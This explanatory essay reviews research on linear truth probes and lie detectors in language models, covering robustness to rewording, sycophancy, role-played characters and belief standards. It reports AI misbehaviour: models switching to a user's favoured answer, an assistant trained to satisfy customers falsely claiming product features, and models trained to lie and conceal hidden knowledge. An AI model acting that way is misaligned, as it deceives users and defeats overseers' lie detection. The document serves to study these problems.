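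Linear probes did less well on more difficult tasks. Poulis and colleagues also used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities ranked true statements about lists of five above false ones in only 57% of pairs, compared with 82% for a probe trained on the longer lists. True and false statements about sums with two or three operations were hard to separate at all. The study didn't examine what the models answered, so it is unclear whether they had failed to work out the answers or had encoded them in a way that linear probes can't read.

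Instructions also change the direction. When the question "Is the following correct?" came before a simple statement about a city, the direction that best separated true statements from false ones was nearly perpendicular to the best direction without the question.

### Changes in wording

If a state represents what a statement says, rewording the statement shouldn't change the state much. Haller and colleagues tested this on ten models by adding typos and stray punctuation, putting words in an unusual order, and translating statements into French and Spanish. They trained and tested probes on the altered statements, so poor results can't be due only to using a probe on unfamiliar data.

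On the original simple statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B ranked true statements above false ones in at least 96% of pairs. The probes got worse as the alterations made the text less probable under the model. The decline was much steeper for questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions (slope −1.76), than for simple statements (slope −0.43). The MMLU decline was just as steep on the questions that the model answered correctly in their normal form. Larger models were not necessarily more robust, and the 70-billion-weight Llama had the steepest decline.

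Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow and depends on resemblance to the training text. That may be too strong. A typo can obscure which city a statement mentions, and then no system could judge the statement as reliably. Translation is better evidence, because a good translation keeps the meaning and translating didn't make the text more surprising. Yet it reduced performance more than one would expect from the other changes. The results do undermine the idea that these models have a single, clear internal marker for "true" that applies to a claim however it is expressed.

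### Several kinds of truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared empirical facts, truths by definition, logical truths, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others.

This success across all five kinds of statement fits the coinciding-feature objection at least as well as it fits a general representation of truth. One of the fictional "truths" was "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which isn't true of the actual world, and one of the ethical examples was "I told the jury the correct information", whose label depends on whether the behaviour is good. The property they share with "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" seems closer to being acceptable to say than to being true. A probe for what a sensible speaker would assert would also transfer across all five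 kinds.

The probes did much worse on sycophantic answers. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after introducing a user with impressive qualifications who favoured a particular answer. They compared cases where the model switched to the user's answer with cases where it kept its own. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth could barely tell the two apart, ordering about 55% of pairs correctly. The probes also failed when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against the instruction.

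A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues therefore think that a model has many truth directions, some general and others specific to one kind of truth, and that a probe trained on one dataset picks up a mixture. This reconciles many conflicting findings, but finding a direction that fits every label doesn't show that the model uses it to represent truth. In a smaller Llama model, shifting activations along most of the specific directions made correct answers more probable relative to wrong ones, while shifting them along the general direction made correct answers less probable. The effects were small and the test used only factual questions, but the results don't support the idea that the general direction guides the model's answers.

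Post-training also seems to change how the model represents these kinds of truth. Probes trained on four of them classified 74% of the sycophancy pairs correctly in the base version of the 70-billion-weight Llama and 62% in the chat version. Perhaps training a model to please people separates its representation of what is true from its representation of what it should say to the user, though this comparison can't show that the change in the activations causes the sycophancy.

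### Popular mistakes and characters who believe them

Researchers could test the objection with widely believed falsehoods, such as "People use only a tenth of their brains." They could train a probe on ordinary facts, where truth and common belief agree, and then test it on these misconceptions. A probe that tracks common belief should rank each misconception above its correction.

Haller and colleagues included TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that tempt people into such mistakes, and their probes separated right from wrong answers with accuracy well above chance. But they trained those probes on TruthfulQA itself, using labels that marked which answers were right. The result shows that the activations distinguish many misconceptions from their corrections. It doesn't show whether a probe trained on ordinary facts would classify the misconceptions or the corrections as true.

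Researchers can also have a model play a character with false beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They collected 8,916 answers, half from the characters and half from the ordinary assistant. They defined the model's "default belief" as the answer the assistant consistently gives when it has no incentive to lie.

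On these answers, most existing probes ranked the assistant's true answers above the characters' false ones in 86% to 94% of pairs. However, a probe could do this by detecting the instruction to play a flat-earther. The researchers therefore placed both answers after that instruction, so that only the answers differed. They also built tests in which truth conflicted with another feature. In the compliance test, for example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", followed it.

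The table gives the percentage of pairs that each probe ranked correctly in Llama 3.3 70B. A probe that scores below 50% tends to rank the falsehood above the truth.

| What the probe trained on | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against likelihood | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 89.9 | 88.5 | 100 | 10.5 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 86.2 | 43.8 | 39.9 | 17.0 |
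| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 90.1 | 32.8 | 100 | 14.1 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt's information | 90.6 | 90.1 | 63.9 | 3.2 |
| Facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 98.0 | 97.6 | 100 | 100 |

The last row is a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Some of its training prompts told the model to answer wrongly, so the true answer went against the instructions and was improbable. This separated truth from compliance and likelihood in the training data, so it's not surprising that the probe passed the tests for those two features. Its success with the characters is more impressive because its training data didn't include any.

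This is good evidence that activations can carry information about the default answer even while the model plays someone who rejects it. It doesn't fully answer Herrmann and Levinstein, because truth, the assistant's opinion and educated common belief still coincide almost everywhere in the data. The researchers discarded every question on which the assistant disagreed with the facts, and most people today also reject what the flat-earther and the medieval physician say. Other features may coincide with truth as well. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all the special tests but ranked only 17% of pairs correctly when both answers followed the same character prompt.

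### Facts that a model doesn't state

In the studies so far, the prompt usually gave the model some reason to say something false. Gekhman and colleagues, whose classifier favoured "Volvo Buses" over "BMW", looked for facts that a model fails to state even when it has good reason to. They used about 1,700 questions about people's spouses and the makers, record labels and writers of various works and products. For each question, they paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. In the Volvo case, the classifier scored the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, but the model was more likely to produce the correct answer in only three.

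Across three models, the classifier's result was on average 40% higher than the best result from the models' outputs. The gap varied between models, at 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where no correct answer appeared in any wording and the official answer had a probability below 1%.

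A random ranking would produce some of these cases. With one correct answer and five wrong ones, it would rank the correct answer first about 17% of the time, but with a hundred wrong ones, only about 1% of the time. Luck can't explain the average gap, which was statistically significant for every model and type of question.

The classifier's ranking is also evidence that it had not just learned how likely the model was to give an answer. Its training examples could have taught it that, because the correct answer was the one the model was more likely to give, and the wrong one came from sampling at a setting that makes unusual answers more common. But a classifier that tracked likelihood would have favoured "BMW" and would hardly have put first an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples. This ranking is better evidence than a high score on a test set where the likely answers are also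 the true ones.

It's less clear that "knowledge" is the right word. The classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples which differences between activations accompany correct answers, and nobody has shown that the model uses those differences in the same way. The practical conclusion is more secure. Choosing answers by the classifier's score gave 23.7% accuracy when the only options were the model's own answers, and 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer by hand wherever the model had failed to produce it.

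### Claims and the model's own probabilities

A model may also have the right information and say whatever pleases the user. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to truth, as opposed to lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to depart from it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure this indifference with the index

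BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the probability p that a model gives to a statement and its explicit claim, which counts as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". If the claims follow the probabilities, r is near 1 and the index is near 0. Systematic lying would make r close to −1, which also gives an index near 0. An index near 1 is meant to indicate indifference.

The researchers tested models as shopping assistants. A customer wanted a product with some feature, such as 5G, and the assistant's information about the cheapest product showed that it had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or did not mention the feature. They compared Llama 3 8B before and after training that rewarded it for satisfying customers. The share of replies claiming that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the information was missing, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the information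 showed that the product lacked the feature. The index rose by 0.285.

Liang and colleagues call p the model's "internal belief", but they measured it by asking the model a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability of its answer. They did not use a truth probe, so the disagreement is between two of the model's outputs. It still suggests that the training changed what the model told customers much more than what it would answer when asked directly.

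The index is weaker evidence that the model is indifferent to truth than the percentages are that it makes misleading claims. Suppose a model gives ten statements probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If it claims that a statement is true whenever the probability is above 0.5, the index is 0.13. If it does so whenever the probability is above 0.1, the index is 0.48. The claims depend completely on the probabilities in both cases, and only the threshold differs. The trained assistant may likewise have a lower threshold for making claims. A salesperson who says "Yes, it has 5G" when there is a one-in-ten chance of it is misleading customers, but is not ignoring the evidence altogether.

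### When a trained falsehood is a lie

On a common definition, lying is stating what you believe to be false. To test whether probes detect lies, researchers need models that believe that what they say is false, and Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* (2026) that earlier experiments often lacked such models. Suppose developers train a model to say that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, and then it is lying. But it may have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may have learned to print "green" by reflex, without treating the sentence as false. In the last two cases the model isn't lying, so a probe that doesn't flag the statement hasn't missed a lie.

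The researchers trained 13 models with hidden behaviours and looked for evidence of belief in the reasoning that the models write before answering. One model had learned that its user was female. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine "je suis allée". When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it should deny knowing, and did so. Because the model used the information in an unrelated task, its denial is a much better candidate for a lie than a statement from a model that only repeats a trained falsehood.

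Cooney and colleagues compared four lie detectors: two activation probes, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a language model that read the tested model's written reasoning. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing would score 0.50. When prompts told models to lie, the detectors' median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85. On models trained to lie, the three detectors that didn't read the reasoning fell to 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65. The detector that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the researchers chose models whose beliefs appeared in their reasoning.

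Circularity is hard to avoid when testing a lie detector on language models. To know that a test contains lies, researchers must already have some way to find out what the model believes, which is what the detector was supposed to provide. For some models, researchers can find this out from the model's written reasoning, but the test would leave out a model that hides its beliefs there too.

### Four standards for belief

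Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** The state should usually be right about questions on which we expect the model to have true beliefs. Someone deceived by misleading evidence can have reasonable beliefs that are false, but what is reasonable for a model to believe is much harder to test.
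- **Coherence.** The state should respect logic and probability, and survive rephrasing. If it marks "Paris is in France" as very likely, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as very unlikely. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts, since the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and job applicants. Otherwise we couldn't use it on a subject where we don't already know what the model believes.
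- **Use.** The model should rely on the state as one relies on a belief. If researchers make a model's state for "umbrellas keep people dry" look like that of a falsehood, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella for the rain.

Each standard excludes states that would pass some of the others. Azaria and Mitchell selected for accuracy and Burns and colleagues for coherence, but neither standard was enough to rule out features like common belief. Adding uniformity and use helps, but common belief could also be uniform, and using it would help a model predict what people write. The four standards therefore rule out some of the features that coincide with truth, but not all of them.

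Of these standards, the truth directions found so far do best on accuracy. Negation seems to be less of a problem in later layers, but the results on wording count against coherence. The failure on sycophantic answers counts against uniformity unless the training data is very broad. Use has the least evidence, apart from tests in which the model only has to label statements true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that use is hard to test for belief, because a true belief helps an honest speaker and a liar in different ways. They also regard uniformity as partly a matter of our convenience, since a model could track truth by a different method for each subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single state that a probe could read.

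Even a state that represents a statement as true may not be a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether models have beliefs, because nearly every theory of belief also requires stable dispositions to act. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella and warn a friend who is about to leave. A model that says it is raining in one conversation and plans a picnic in the next may represent the rain both times without being stably disposed to act on it. Goldstein and Levinstein find models' behaviour in games suggestive of such dispositions, but not decisive.

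If a model has representations but no beliefs, its statements can conflict with its internal states without being lies, because it isn't stating what it believes to be false. The French translation is interesting partly because the same information affected more than one kind of behaviour, which is a small step towards the missing dispositions.

### Four combinations of score and statement

Suppose a model makes a statement and a truth probe scores it. The statement may be true or false, and the probe may favour "true" or "false":

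| Statement | Probe favours | What could produce this | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" | An accurate answer; a character who happens to be right | That the model is sincere, or would say the same to another user |
| True | "False" | A true statement made against an instruction to lie; a failed attempt to deceive; a faulty probe | That the model disbelieves what it said |
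| False | "True" | A mistake; a misconception from the training text; a character whose view the probe follows | That the model is honest |
| False | "False" | A lie; role-play; a wrong answer on request; a failure to produce an answer it ranks higher | An intention to deceive |

A false statement that a probe scores as "true" is often an honest mistake. If the model's training text repeats an error, the statement and the internal state behind it can be wrong in the same way. But the probe may have missed a lie, as the detectors often did with the models Cooney and colleagues trained. If the probe tracks common opinion, it may also be wrong in the same way as the model. To support the diagnosis of error, researchers would need to show that the model gives the same wrong answer when nobody has a stake in it, and uses that answer in other tasks.

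When a statement is true but the probe scores it "false", the probe is usually the first thing to suspect. "(13)" was the right answer, but most of the probes gave it a lower score because it broke the formatting rule. The mismatch can also occur when the probe is working correctly. If a person tries to deceive someone by saying something she wrongly believes is false, she tells the truth by accident, and a model with false internal states could do the same.

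Lie detectors are meant to flag false statements that have a "false" score. If lies are rare, most alarms will be false. For example, if one answer in a hundred is a lie and a detector correctly classifies 65% of lies and 65% of honest answers, fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct.

Role-play can produce the same mismatch, as it did when the flat-earther's answers conflicted with the assistant's. Von Klinski and colleagues choose to count these answers as lies because a false claim can harm a user regardless of what produced it. That is reasonable for a safety monitor, but an actor who says that the Earth is flat isn't lying, and if the user asked for the performance, nobody has been deceived. Asking the same question without the character prompt can show whether the character changed the answer, but not whether the model was pretending or had taken on the character's view for the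 length of the conversation.

Gemma's answer "BMW" also belongs in this group, but Gemma wasn't prompted to lie or play a character, and naming the wrong company served no obvious purpose. A failure to carry the better answer from its internal states into its output explains the case at least as well as insincerity does.
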